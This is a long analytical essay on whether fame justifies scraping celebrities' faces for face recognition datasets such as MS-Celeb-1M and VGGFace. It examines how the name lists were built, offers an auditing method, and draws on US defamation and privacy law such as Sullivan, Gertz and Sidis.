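# Whether public-figure status justifies scraping face images for machine learning

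## How face datasets of famous people are built, and the assumption behind them

A face dataset is a collection of photographs of faces, usually labeled with each person's name or an identifying code. Computer scientists use them to build and test face recognition software, which judges whether two pictures show the same person or identifies an unknown face. Many of the best-known datasets consist of photographs of famous people. Their makers took a list of actors, politicians and other well-known people, searched for each name on an image search engine, kept the faces it returned and released the dataset to other researchers. They generally did not ask the people pictured for permission.

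Whether it was permissible to collect these images without asking depends a good deal on how fame affects a person's claims. A public figure is someone whose role, fame or part in a public controversy makes some facts about them a matter of legitimate public interest, though the law and dataset makers draw the line in different places. The public-figure justification holds that this status makes it permissible to collect and use images of someone's face without asking. Dataset makers seldom wrote this justification down, so it has to be inferred from what they did and the reasons they gave.

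### What the software learns from a famous face

Two photographs of one person can differ in angle, light, expression and decades of age, while passport photos of two strangers taken by the same photographer may look much alike. Recognition software has to learn from examples which of these differences to ignore, so it needs pictures of many people, several of each, correctly labelled by person.

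A film star has thousands of captioned portraits online, taken by different photographers at different events, while private citizens rarely have a hundred. Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, called celebrities and public figures the largest source of data "in the wild", the field's phrase for pictures not posed for research. He attributed their appeal to the number of images per person. Long careers also help in training software to recognise a face as it ages. The Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset was built for this purpose with photographs of 2,000 people from IMDb, the online film database.

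A common way to train is to treat every person in the dataset as a category and have a neural network guess the category of each picture, with a correction after each mistake. To do this well the network has to compute, for any picture, a list of numbers that comes out nearly the same for one person's pictures and different for another's. That list is the face template. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WebFace260M*, used templates of 512 numbers. They compared two templates *a* and *b* by cosine similarity,

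cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. Two pictures filed under one name that scored above 0.95 counted as duplicates.

Images in a training set shape a face recognition network, while those in a search database, which researchers call a gallery, are used later to look people up. A trained network can compute a template for a face that was not in its training data, so police can find a suspect whose picture was never in a training set. The finished system may also be unable to name someone whose photographs helped train it. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007) builds this separation into its rules by excluding anyone pictured in a test pair from the corresponding training data.

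Training a face recognition network can also teach it to identify the people in its training data. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft dataset whose stated purpose was to identify celebrities, and a network that outputs a person's identity directly. In a test on 500 celebrities, with the confidence threshold set so that 95% of its answers were correct, the network gave an answer for 72.8% of randomly chosen pictures and 44.2% of a deliberately hard set. It could recognise these celebrities because they were in its training data. Anyone who has a copy of a dataset sorted by name can also use it as a search database, whatever its makers intended.

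### From photo sessions to web searches

Early researchers often photographed people who had consented. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which together hold about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. They divided the field's history at three points: the FERET database in 1996, Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007, and Facebook's DeepFace system in 2014.

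The older method of photographing people in person was expensive. FERET received $6.5 million from the US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its fifteen photography sessions over three years produced 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Papers from this period often record informed consent. For example, the organisers of a government test in 2000 reported that their subjects were unpaid volunteers who knew the purpose and had agreed to it.

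Huang and colleagues then showed that face datasets could be built from news photographs on the web. They argued on scientific grounds that a studio dataset requires someone to decide how many subjects should smile or wear sunglasses, and nobody knows the right proportions, whereas press pictures already vary. Facebook trained DeepFace on a much larger set, four million images from its own users' profiles, and the system came close to human accuracy. According to Raji and Fried, the average dataset held 11,250 images in the period that began with FERET, 46,308 in the next period and 2.6 million after 2014. They argue that consent and records of who was in the data became unmanageable at this scale.

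The earlier period had problems too, since government collections also drew on mugshots and visa photographs. A single US government benchmark accounts for 14.4 million of the 17.7 million people in the survey. The web's specific effect was to let a small university team assemble a large dataset cheaply, without meeting any of the subjects.

### The pipeline

A name-list dataset is built by searching the web for each name on a list of supposedly famous people. A web-scale crawl uses no list and takes in anyone pictured. Makers of name-list datasets follow much the same steps each time, though they vary the order of the middle ones.

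Face datasets of famous people start with a list of names. VGGFace, an Oxford dataset, began with about 5,000 names taken from IMDb's celebrity list in order of popularity, according to Harvey's page on *VGG Face* (2021). Guo and colleagues at Microsoft took the real people listed in Freebase, a large open database of facts, ranked them by how often they appeared on the web and kept the top million. They supplied training pictures for the top 100,000. Zhu and colleagues reused that million-name list and added three million names from IMDb, so anyone Microsoft had wrongly counted as a celebrity could end up in the later dataset too.

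The next step is scraping, the automated copying of material from websites or search engines. Kumar, Berg and colleagues built PubFig, a Columbia University dataset, by searching for each person's name on Google Images, Flickr and other services (*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, 2009). Guo and colleagues fetched about 100 pictures per name. Zhu and colleagues fetched from 200 pictures per name for the top tenth of their list down to 25 for the bottom 40%, and collected about 265 million images in total.

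A search for a name also returns pictures of co-stars, spouses and namesakes, and dataset makers have put very different amounts of work into removing them. The Oxford team used software to rank the pictures, which sped up the work of human annotators. Guo and colleagues spent hundreds of hours checking about 30,000 test pictures by hand, with at least two judges for each. They did not clean the ten million training pictures, reasoning that there were too many to check by hand and that neural networks tolerate some error. Zhu and colleagues later put the error rate in that training set at around 50%.

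For their own dataset Zhu and colleagues automated the cleaning:

1. An existing network computes a template for every face in the folder for one name.
2. A clustering program groups similar templates, and only the largest group survives, on the assumption that most search results show the right person.
3. The software compares the average templates of different folders. It merges two folders that score above 0.7 and deletes the smaller one when the score falls between 0.5 and 0.7.
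4. A new network trains on what remains, then takes over the cleaning and starts again from the original pile.

Three rounds of this, plus the removal of duplicates and of people who appear in standard tests, reduced the dataset from 260.9 million faces under 4 million names to 42.5 million faces under 2.06 million names. The software also computed templates for the discarded faces. Many of these presumably belonged to bystanders who were never on the list, and whose faces can't be used on the grounds that someone else is famous.

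A detector finds the face, and software cuts it out, discarding most of the photograph, and usually straightens it. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, each result is a square of 250 by 250 pixels. Researchers have a good technical reason to hide the remaining surroundings too. Kumar and colleagues blacked out the faces in test pairs and found that people could still tell whether two pictures showed the same person 94% of the time, from hair, clothes and background alone, so they limited their software to the face. The image that reaches the network no longer shows the press conference or premiere that made the picture newsworthy.

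Dataset builders take some labels from the search and add others. The simplest label is the person's name. Guo and colleagues attached a Freebase code, which links to details such as profession and date of birth, and suggested that others might use the data to train a gender classifier. Zhu and colleagues added age, race and gender. CelebA, a 2015 dataset of celebrities, has forty yes-or-no labels per image, including "chubby", "double chin" and "attractive". Raji and Fried criticised several of these as insulting or impossible to define consistently. An actor who accepts being photographed at a premiere has not also published such judgments of her appearance.

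The last step is to release the dataset. Guo and colleagues distributed thumbnails and cropped faces for the convenience of other researchers. The PubFig team released only web addresses because copyright prevented them from distributing the pictures, according to Columbia University's *PubFig Download v1.0*. The VGGFace team did the same for the same reason, according to the dataset's licence. The rights both teams considered before release were those of the copyright holders.

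### The main datasets

| Dataset | Year | Source of the names | People | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 2007 | Captions of news photographs | 5,749 | 13,233 |
| PubFig | 2009 | Celebrities and politicians | 200 | 58,797 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | IMDb | 695 | 141,130 |
| VGGFace | 2015 | IMDb | 2,622 | 2.6 million |
| CelebA | 2015 | Celebrities in the earlier CelebFaces+ set | 10,177 | 202,599 |
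| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | Freebase | 100,000 | about 10 million |
| WebFace260M | 2021 | MS-Celeb-1M list and IMDb | 4 million | 260 million |

The table includes Labeled Faces in the Wild because it set the pattern for the other datasets, although it is not strictly a name-list dataset. Its makers began with photographs and took the names from the captions. It has only one picture each for 4,069 of its people, while PubFig averages about 300 per person. Kumar and colleagues announced PubFig with 60,000 images, and Columbia University now lists 58,797. Harvey's page on *FaceScrub* (2021) gives the number of public figures in that dataset as 695, while Guo and colleagues put it at 530.

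### The reasons the makers gave

Guo and colleagues give the most explicit reasons for choosing celebrities. They wrote that recognising celebrities "represents public interest" and has direct uses, such as captioning images and analysing news video. They also wrote that the web has enough information to build a large dataset that others may train on and redistribute under licence only for popular celebrities. They noted that security agencies also have many labelled faces but cannot share them.

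Lawyers and journalists use "public interest" for what the public has good reason to know, so in a debate about privacy the phrase sounds weightier than it is here. Guo and colleagues mean that most users of an image search would rather have it recognise a celebrity than an ordinary person. This claim about demand may well be true, but it leaves open whether the celebrity has any say.

The Oxford researchers Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015) argued from fairness between laboratories. In *Deep Face Recognition*, they observed that Google had trained its latest system on 200 million images of eight million people, almost three orders of magnitude more than any public dataset offered. They built VGGFace to narrow the gap and made it freely available to researchers. There is a decent public argument for closing the gap, because if only two or three companies can train such systems, outsiders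 will struggle to reproduce or challenge their results. Zhu and colleagues gave the same reason six years later, when they could point to a Facebook training set of 500 million faces.

Harvey argued that the release of VGGFace assumed celebrity biometrics are "a free and public commodity", and noted that a US intelligence research agency had helped to fund the work. The funding bears on the dataset's purpose and complicates the contrast between poor academics and rich companies, but it does not narrow the gap between them. His objection to treating biometrics as a commodity is stronger, because it identifies an assumption that the Oxford argument leaves undefended.

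The full argument would be roughly that good recognition research needs many labelled pictures of each person, that outside the big companies these are available only for famous people, and that researchers may therefore use famous people's pictures without asking. The first two claims are practical, and in 2015 they were at least plausible. The conclusion is about permission, and it follows only with a further premise about what famous people have given up or how little the use affects them. A company's possession of 200 million faces does not provide that premise, since the company may not have been entitled to them either.

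Raji and Fried list crawling only celebrities and public figures among the ways later dataset makers tried to handle privacy, along with restricting access and sharing links instead of images. On this more generous reading, the makers saw that scraping faces was a sensitive matter and chose the people they thought had the least to lose. Some of them probably did think this way, which is more respectable than indifference. But the choice still rests on a claim about rights, or at least about harm, that needs an argument.

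The demand for more data also makes it harder to limit datasets to famous people. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues (2016), in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, noted that celebrity datasets had stopped at a few thousand people and that a million distinct celebrities would be hard to find. Harvey reports that the MegaFace training data came instead from the albums of 48,383 users of Flickr, the photo-sharing site. In the same year, Microsoft identified a million people for its own dataset and still called them celebrities.

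### "Common practice"

Critics have stated the assumption most clearly. In *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, Hanley and colleagues (2020) wrote that it "seems to be common practice" for researchers who download pictures from the internet to treat "public persons" as people who have given up their privacy. They chose 14 from many datasets of people because each was either widely used or the target of prominent ethical criticism. Eleven had by then gone offline. They listed the kinds of complaint made in academic papers and press coverage, reading until they found no new ones.

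This supports the observation only up to a point. Because Hanley and colleagues selected datasets partly for controversy, the figure of 11 out of 14 is a poor guide to how often face datasets in general are withdrawn. Several of the withdrawals had nothing to do with fame. One dataset showed students filmed on a campus, and another showed customers of a café. Hanley and colleagues give only one example of the assumption, MS-Celeb-1M, and note that its list included private persons. They quote no maker who says that celebrities have no privacy, and Guo and colleagues do not say it in their paper. Hanley and colleagues infer the assumption from what makers do, which is presumably why they wrote "seems". The inference is fair, because makers who collect millions of named faces without asking anyone, and defend the choice by saying that the people are celebrities, must be relying on a similar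 assumption.

Anyone judging a dataset therefore has to supply the argument its makers left out, or find that they can't. The questions below are in order because the public-figure justification does not apply to a person who fails the first.

1. Who is actually in it? Each person must be a public figure, and a place on a list of "celebrities" does not settle that.
2. What does public-figure status give up in law? The rules on defamation and privacy deal with what others may say or publish about a person, and it is unclear how far they reach a face template.
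3. Does fame amount to moral permission, either because the person chose it or because the pictures were already public?
4. What does inclusion do to the person, in training and afterwards, once copies are in circulation?
5. What do the statutes that apply say about faces found online? In Europe it matters who made the image public and for what use; American states and other countries have rules of their own.
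6. Did the makers get consent or, failing that, tell people and give them a workable way to refuse?
7. Could they have done the same research without scraping, with volunteers, licensed pictures or artificial faces?

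## Checking whether the people in a dataset are public figures

Checking who is in a dataset starts with its list of names. MS-Celeb-1M is a good example because Microsoft's researchers described their selection rule in unusual detail and critics have since examined the names.

### How Microsoft arrived at a million celebrities

When Guo and colleagues picked their top million people from Freebase, they left out anyone whose appearance was unknown or unclear. They required that the rest "have/had public attentions", which they measured by how often a person occurred on the web.

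A list of a million celebrities can include people who are not famous. Guo and colleagues reported how many web documents mentioned the people on Microsoft's list. The best-known names each appeared in more than a million documents, but more than 90% of the list appeared in fewer than 30, and some people in what they call the tail had only 1 to 10 mentions. A dentist who once stood for the town council could have that many. This probably explains how Microsoft found a million celebrities in the same year that Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues expected the task to be difficult.

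A low count of web mentions does not prove that someone is private. The count presumably depends on which pages the search engine had indexed and whether software matched each mention to the right person, so a well-known politician from a country with little online press might have few. But web mentions were Microsoft's main evidence of fame, and nine names in ten had hardly any.

Microsoft supplied pictures only for the top 100,000 names, but it is doubtful that even these people were all well known. If more than 900,000 of the million had an *f* below 30, then fewer than 100,000 reached 30. The top 100,000 must therefore include some people below that mark, provided Microsoft used the same count to choose them, as its researchers' description suggests. How many depends on what "more than 90%" means. At 91%, about 10,000 of the 100,000 would fall below 30 documents, and at 95% half of them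 would.

### Why the researchers wanted obscure names

To test recognition software, Guo and colleagues drew 1,500 people from the million. If they had drawn names in proportion to *f*, the test would have contained very few people from the bottom 90% of the list. They therefore gave each person a weight of

*w* = *f*^(1/√5) ≈ *f*^0.447,

and settled on the exponent by trial. A person found in a million documents gets a weight of about 482, and a person found in 30 gets about 4.6. The first is then about 105 times as likely as the second to enter the test, whereas under weighting by *f* itself the ratio would be 33,333. With the adjustment, about a quarter of the test names came from the bottom 90%, which is some 375 people. Without it, less than a tenth would have.

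Guo and colleagues included obscure people in the test because they wanted to measure how much of the million-name list a system could cover, which they could not have done with film stars alone. They kept 1,000 of the test names secret, so contestants could not tell which obscure people would come up and had to prepare for as many as possible. They noted that the training pictures covered only about 75% of the people in the test and encouraged contestants to bring in outside data, which in practice meant collecting the faces of people further down the list. On the contest's web page, they encouraged contestants to build systems "for recognizing millions of people by face".

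Including little-known people was sensible engineering, since a harder test teaches researchers more. But it conflicts with the reason Guo and colleagues gave for choosing celebrities, which was that most users would rather have software recognise popular people than ordinary ones. Few users probably wanted software that recognises someone with six mentions on the web. The test also included pictures of "ordinary people on the web", who were not claimed to be celebrities and were added mainly to hide which faces counted towards the score.

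### Who turned up on the list

For *Microsoft Celeb* (2021), Adam Harvey, a researcher who has documented many of these datasets, matched people in Microsoft's dataset to their Wikipedia descriptions, where these existed, and searched the descriptions for keywords. The word "journalist" matched 798 people with 69,219 images, or about 87 each. He also picked out 24 names to show how far Microsoft had stretched the word "celebrity". Several were critics of surveillance, including the cryptologist Bruce Schneier, the digital rights activist Jillian York and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *Surveillance Capitalism*. Harvey objects that many people on the list merely have to maintain an online presence for their work.

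The figure of 798 shows that the dataset reached well beyond entertainers, but it is not an estimate of how many private people it held. Some journalists present the evening news and are as recognisable as actors. The search also missed people without a Wikipedia description, who are probably less famous than those with one. Harvey says that most of the people pictured are American and British actors. In *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, Roberts (2019) reported for *Fortune* that "many" of the faces belonged to people who were not celebrities, but he gave no number.

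Some press coverage also treated two lists as one. Microsoft distributed pictures of about 100,000 people. For the other 900,000, it distributed only names, as a target list for which researchers could find pictures themselves. Harvey's table of 24 names shows the number of images Microsoft distributed for only eight of them, including Schneier (107) and the artist Ai Weiwei (220). York and Zuboff have no number, so Microsoft had listed them as targets but had not distributed their pictures.

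A 2019 Financial Times story, which ran in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, said that the dataset included "several arguably private individuals". It named the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen, Zuboff, and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission. All four appear in Harvey's table without a number. Brill and Zuboff are odd examples of private people, since Brill had held high public office and Zuboff had written a well-known book. People with only a few web mentions are better examples, but it is hard for a newspaper to build a story around names its readers don't know.

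Others later used the target list to collect more images. According to Harvey, researchers at a joint laboratory of the surveillance company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched for the names and collected about 7 million images of a further 285,000 people. Zhu and colleagues reused the million-name list for WebFace260M and searched for pictures of everyone on it. Anyone checking MS-Celeb-1M should therefore say which list they mean, but for WebFace260M the two lists are nearly the same.

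The Financial Times also contacted people in the database and found that they had not known about it. One of them, the technology and cities writer Adam Greenfield, told the paper that he was "in no sense a public person" and had not given up his right to privacy. He is not among Harvey's 24 names. The Irish Times reports that he was included in the dataset but does not say whether Microsoft distributed his pictures or only his name.

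Greenfield's objection makes two claims, one about whether he is a public figure and one about what a public figure gives up. The first is debatable. He publishes books on technology, which invites discussion of his ideas. Under the definition used here, that may be enough to make some facts about him a matter of legitimate public interest, though probably not the shape of his face. His own opinion doesn't settle whether he is a public figure, because a cabinet minister could also deny being one and be wrong. But Microsoft never considered the question for him or for anyone else. It had a count of web pages, and a writer whose work is online will be mentioned on web pages whether or not anybody would recognise him in the street.

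### Whom each selection rule lets in by mistake

Dataset makers can choose names by web mentions, rank in a film database, profession, or whether a person has held elected office. Each rule lets in some people who should not count as public figures, or who have an unusually strong claim to be left alone.

| Rule | Children | People known through misfortune | The once famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web mentions | Any child in the news | Many, since one disaster can fill thousands of pages | Yes, because old pages still count |
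| Rank in a film database | Child actors | Few, mainly subjects of documentaries | Fewer if the rank reflects current popularity |
| Profession | Child performers and athletes | Few | Yes, unless the makers remove retired people |
| Elected office | Almost none | Almost none | Former office-holders, unless the rule requires a current post |

A film database works tolerably well if dataset makers take only people near the top, as the VGGFace team did. It works less well when they take nearly everyone, because film databases list camera assistants and actors who speak a single line as well as stars. Zhu and colleagues counted almost four million "celebrity names" on IMDb and used three million, because search engines returned no public image of some of the others. To count as a celebrity, a person needed an IMDb entry and a picture that a search engine could find. Three years earlier, *The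 Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had put the number of celebrities on IMDb with official and gallery photos at about 300,000. The site no doubt grew in between, but the gap suggests that most of the three million were people nobody had publicised.

Profession is a better guide if the dataset's makers choose the professions carefully. VGGFace2, the successor to VGGFace, drew on what Zhu and colleagues call "celebrities and famous people such as professors and politicians". Politicians are a reasonable choice, but most professors are unknown outside their field. Google used a much narrower definition of celebrity for its recognition service. Elected office is the easiest criterion to apply and wrongly includes the fewest people, though it would include village councillors. It would also exclude the actors and musicians who appear in most of the pictures,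 which is presumably why none of the main datasets relies on it.

Children deserve separate treatment because fame was seldom their own decision. In *A review of face recognition against longitudinal child faces*, Ricanek, Bhardwaj and Sodomsky (2015) built a public database of child celebrities from pictures on the web to test how well software recognises a face that is still growing. One of their tests used a gallery of 301 children. The research question is fair, and the best system they tried identified only 25% of the faces correctly. But a child actor's parents usually signed the contract, and a rule based only on fame doesn't take this into account.

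Checking only the names in a dataset also fails to identify childhood pictures of people who became famous later. To show the variety in their data, Guo and colleagues printed a set of pictures filed under Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, including one said to date from his time in high school. Jobs was a public figure when Microsoft collected the picture, but he was an unknown teenager when someone took it.

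Any rule that treats people in the news as public figures will also cover people who are there through misfortune. Labeled Faces in the Wild grew out of a collection of half a million captioned pictures from Yahoo News, according to Harvey's *Origins and Endpoints* (2021), and a caption may name a crime victim as easily as a president. The crime may well be newsworthy, and the law has its own tests for how far that makes the victim a public figure. But victims did nothing to seek attention, and many would much rather not have it. People who were famous decades ago are in a similar but milder position. Microsoft deliberately included them with the phrase "have/had public attentions", and its list has birth dates going back to 1846, so a fair number of the people on it must be dead.

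### The wrong face under a famous name

Even a perfect list of names does not keep other people's faces out of the dataset. Agency photographs often show a celebrity with someone else. *VGG Face* gives the example of a stock picture of the comedian John Oliver and his wife at a White House dinner, which the Oxford team listed under his name. Zhu and colleagues kept only the largest face in each group picture. This removes most people in the background, but it keeps the wrong face whenever the companion stands nearer to the camera.

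Common names cause the same trouble. Guo and colleagues noted that makers of earlier datasets usually dropped names shared by several celebrities, such as Mike Smith, because a search would mix them up. Guo's team kept these names to include as many celebrities as possible. Most results for a famous Mike Smith will probably be right, but a search for one with eight web mentions is likely to return mostly other Mike Smiths, few of whom are on any list of celebrities.

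Wang and colleagues sorted pictures by hand from several datasets, including a selection of 3.7 million from MS-Celeb-1M, according to whether the identity given was correct, wrong or doubtful. They calculated a lower error rate by counting the doubtful cases as correct, and a higher one by counting them as wrong. They concluded that face datasets of more than a million images typically have error rates above 30%.

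That figure is too high for our purpose here, by an unknown amount. Wang and colleagues distinguish "label flips", where the face belongs to somebody else on the list, from "outliers", where it belongs to nobody on it. Putting a picture of one film star under another's name trains the software on a false label, but both people are still famous, so only the outliers count against the public-figure justification.

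### Crawls without a list of names

The makers of a dataset built from a list of names can at least say whom they meant to include. A web-scale crawl has no such list, and most of the people pictured could not be called public figures. *DataComp CommonPool*, released in 2023, is one of the largest public examples, with 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. The release contains links to the pictures, which each user then downloads.

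Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited the CommonPool dataset by downloading a random 0.1%, or 12.8 million samples. They searched the captions, and any text visible in the images, for the names of 48,000 well-known people, each with a Wikipedia biography in at least 15 languages. After removing names that are also fashion brands or ordinary phrases, they found about 113,000 samples that contained one of the remaining names.

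CommonPool's makers ran a face detector called SCRFD on the images and released its results with the dataset. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 randomly chosen images. Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of them, and SCRFD had found faces in about 25,000. At those rates, the 12.8 million samples would include 2.4 to 3.2 million images with faces. The 113,000 samples that mention a famous name would make up only 3.5% to 4.6% of those images, even if every one showed the named person's face.

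The comparison is rough because many captions do not name the person shown, the detectors sometimes mistake drawings for people, and many national politicians would not meet the threshold of a biography in 15 languages. The true share of public figures is therefore probably higher than 5%, but it would have to be more than ten times that for them to be a majority. The dataset's other contents make this unlikely. Hong and colleagues estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés from people they could trace online, and many of the résumés they examined included a photograph of the applicant.

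CommonPool's makers tried to hide faces rather than rely on the people shown being famous. Their download software blurs every face found by the detector SCRFD, although users can switch the blurring off. To test how well this worked, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 images, and it found faces in 1,445 where SCRFD had found none. They checked all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaling this up to 12.8 billion samples gives between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces, at 95% confidence. They regard this as a lower bound because Rekognition misses faces too. Most of these faces are small and would be hard to identify from the image alone, but 48 of the 854 images clearly showed a child under 13, and 52 came with a name.

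### A procedure for checking a list

Nobody can research 100,000 people one by one in a reasonable time, but a random sample gives a usable answer.

1. **Settle the list and the definition.** Decide whether the check covers people with pictures in the dataset or everyone on a target list. Write down what makes someone a public figure before looking at any names.
2. **Draw names at random, giving each the same chance.** Microsoft's own test names would not do, because the weighting favoured famous people and three-quarters of them came from the top tenth of the list.
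3. **Classify each person by role.** National politicians and established performers pass. People with no public role fail, and so do people known only through a misfortune. Minor authors, local journalists and people who left public life long ago can go down as doubtful. Count children separately, even famous ones. Two people should classify each name independently and then compare notes.
4. **Estimate the share who fail, twice.** Follow Wang and colleagues and count the doubtful cases first as passes and then as failures.
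5. **Report the uncertainty.** For a share *p* in a sample of *n* names, the 95% interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

As a hypothetical example, suppose a dataset has 100,000 names and the checkers draw 400. They find 236 clear public figures, 60 doubtful cases and 104 people who are clearly not public figures. If the doubtful cases count as public figures, the share who are not is 104/400, or 26%, with a margin of 4.3 percentage points either way. If the doubtful cases don't count, the share is 164/400, or 41%, with a margin of 4.8 points. The checkers should report that between about 22% and 46% of the people in the dataset, or 22,000 to 46,000, are not public figures.

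Checking 1,600 names instead of 400 would halve the margins of error, but it would not narrow the gap between 26% and 41%. That gap comes from disagreement over what a public figure is, and the checkers can narrow it only by defending a stricter or looser definition. Even if all 400 people had passed, the share of failures in the full dataset could still be as high as about 0.75% (roughly 3/*n*), or 750 people.

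A dataset maker who got the illustrative result could not use the public-figure justification for the whole dataset. The sample shows roughly how many people are not public figures but does not identify them, so the maker would have to check the full list and remove them, or find another justification for keeping them.

The same method works for pictures. The checkers draw images at random, see whether each face belongs to the person named, and count faces of people who aren't on the list separately from mix-ups between two people who are. This takes far less work than cleaning a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues needed 50 annotators for a month to clean two million pictures from IMDb, whereas two people could probably check a few hundred names in a week.

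## What public-figure status gives up in defamation and privacy law

A national politician or a film star will count as a public figure under any sensible check of a name list. Both have given up some legal protection. Judges have defined that loss fairly exactly in disputes over newspaper articles, advertisements and press photographs, mostly long before anyone used software to compare faces. Their reasons for taking a claim away from famous people help to show whether the same loss extends to a face dataset.

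### Lives that have "ceased to be private"

American privacy law grew out of *The Right to Privacy*, an article by Warren and Brandeis in the December 1890 Harvard Law Review. They argued that courts should protect people from unwanted publicity, and their complaint was partly about cameras. When a portrait required a sitting, the customer could rely on his contract with the photographer to keep the picture from circulating. Newer cameras let strangers photograph people without their knowledge, and the people photographed had no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis therefore wanted a right that held against everyone. They thought the simplest case for it was a private individual who wanted to prevent "public portraiture".

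Warren and Brandeis proposed less protection for people who had "in varying degrees" renounced the right to live out of public view. A newspaper that reported a private man's stammer or bad spelling would wrong him, but it could properly report both if he were running for Congress. A man lost protection "to whatever degree and in whatever connection" his life had ceased to be private. The candidate loses the power to stop publication of facts that bear on his public role, so that voters can judge him. Warren and Brandeis added that everyone, in public life or not, could keep some things from popular curiosity.

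"The Right to Privacy" partly supports dataset makers. Warren and Brandeis described the right over portraits as that of someone who has "remained a private individual", which implies that a public person's claim is weaker. They also thought the right ended once a person published the facts himself or agreed to their publication, although sharing something for a restricted purpose did not count. An actor's publicity photograph has presumably been published in this sense. But they were thinking of pictures that people would look at, and they used cameras to argue that a new technique can make old rules inadequate.

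### The actual malice rule

"Public figure" became a term of constitutional law through defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the New York Times over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. Among other errors, the advertisement said that the police had "ringed" a college campus when they had only deployed near it, and that Martin Luther King had been arrested seven times when he had been arrested four times. An Alabama jury awarded Sullivan $500,000.

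In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a libel award and held that a public official could recover damages for a falsehood about his official conduct only by proving "actual malice". The term means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has little to do with spite. The justices reasoned that critics who had to guarantee every factual claim would withhold even true statements for fear of being unable to prove them in court.

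In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to public figures outside government, and in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) it explained who they were and why the law should treat them differently. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a youth a policeman had shot dead. A magazine run by the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely called him a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. The justices observed that public figures usually have better access to the media than private people, and so a more realistic chance of answering false statements. They gave more weight to voluntary exposure, reasoning that people who seek office or push themselves to the front of a controversy "invite attention and comment", and that the media may assume they have accepted a greater risk of defamatory falsehood.

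The justices also described two ways of becoming a public figure. A few people are so widely famous that they are public figures "for all purposes and in all contexts", and lawyers call them all-purpose public figures. More commonly, someone enters a particular controversy and becomes a public figure only for "a limited range of issues". In a 1979 case described in *Section 5.26 Limited Purpose Public Figures* (2016), the Court required for this limited status that the person had taken part in the subject, however newsworthy it was.

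Gertz was neither kind of public figure. He had been an officer of civic groups and had published several books and articles on law, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. Many of the writers and academics on Microsoft's celebrity list are probably in much the same position. Someone may be well known among people who study surveillance without having the "general fame or notoriety in the community" that the Court required of an all-purpose public figure.

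The justices expected involuntary public figures to be "exceedingly rare", but the legal scholar Strasser notes that lower courts have put several plaintiffs in this group, sometimes only because of family connections.

A public figure can still sue over a lie, but she loses the easier route to damages open to private people, who may need to prove only carelessness. This benefits people who make statements about her and is meant to keep fear of a lawsuit from silencing them.

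### When the press may publish the truth

Defamation law is no help against a story that is true. For that a person needs privacy law, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American judge-made law, divides into four wrongs:

- **Intrusion:** prying into someone's solitude or private affairs in a highly offensive way.
- **Appropriation:** using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit.
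- **Publicity given to private life:** publicising private facts when this would be highly offensive and the public has no legitimate concern with them.
- **False light:** knowingly or recklessly giving the public a false and highly offensive impression of someone.

Fame matters most in claims over publicity given to private life, because the publisher can argue that the information is of legitimate concern to the public. Lawyers call this the newsworthiness defence.

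Public figures can lose some of their legal privacy even after they leave public life, as William James Sidis did. He lectured to mathematicians at eleven, graduated from Harvard at sixteen, and later took a job as a clerk and hid from the press. In 1937 The New Yorker traced him to a rented room in Boston and described its untidiness, his odd laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers. In *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called the article "merciless" but ruled for the magazine. The judges conceded that Sidis would have won under the stricter standards of Warren and Brandeis. But they permitted "limited scrutiny" of the private life of anyone who had become a public figure, even unwillingly, and they thought the public still had an interest in whether the prodigy had fulfilled his promise. They reserved an exception for revelations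 so intimate and unwarranted as to outrage the community's sense of decency.

The American Law Institute's commentary in *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977) includes an example closely based on Sidis. The commentary distinguishes people who seek attention from people who merely receive it. An actor, a prizefighter or a public officer cannot complain when the press pictures or discusses what they do in that capacity. Involuntary public figures include people accused of crimes and victims of crimes and accidents. They are therefore common in privacy law, whereas the Supreme Court expected them to be very rare in defamation law. As a result, someone known only through misfortune can be a public figure in privacy law but a private person in defamation law.

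Public figures do not all lose the same amount of privacy. The Institute asks for a reasonable proportion between the event that made someone known and the private facts the press reveals. A reporter may look much further into the past of a president or a murderer than into that of a woman hit by a car. Even a film actress may keep some intimate details private, such as her sexual relations. The passage of time does not automatically restore a person's privacy, but it counts in favour of someone who has gone back to an ordinary life. Public figures lose their claim over true facts that help people understand them or the events they were part of, and they lose it to publishers and, through them, to readers.

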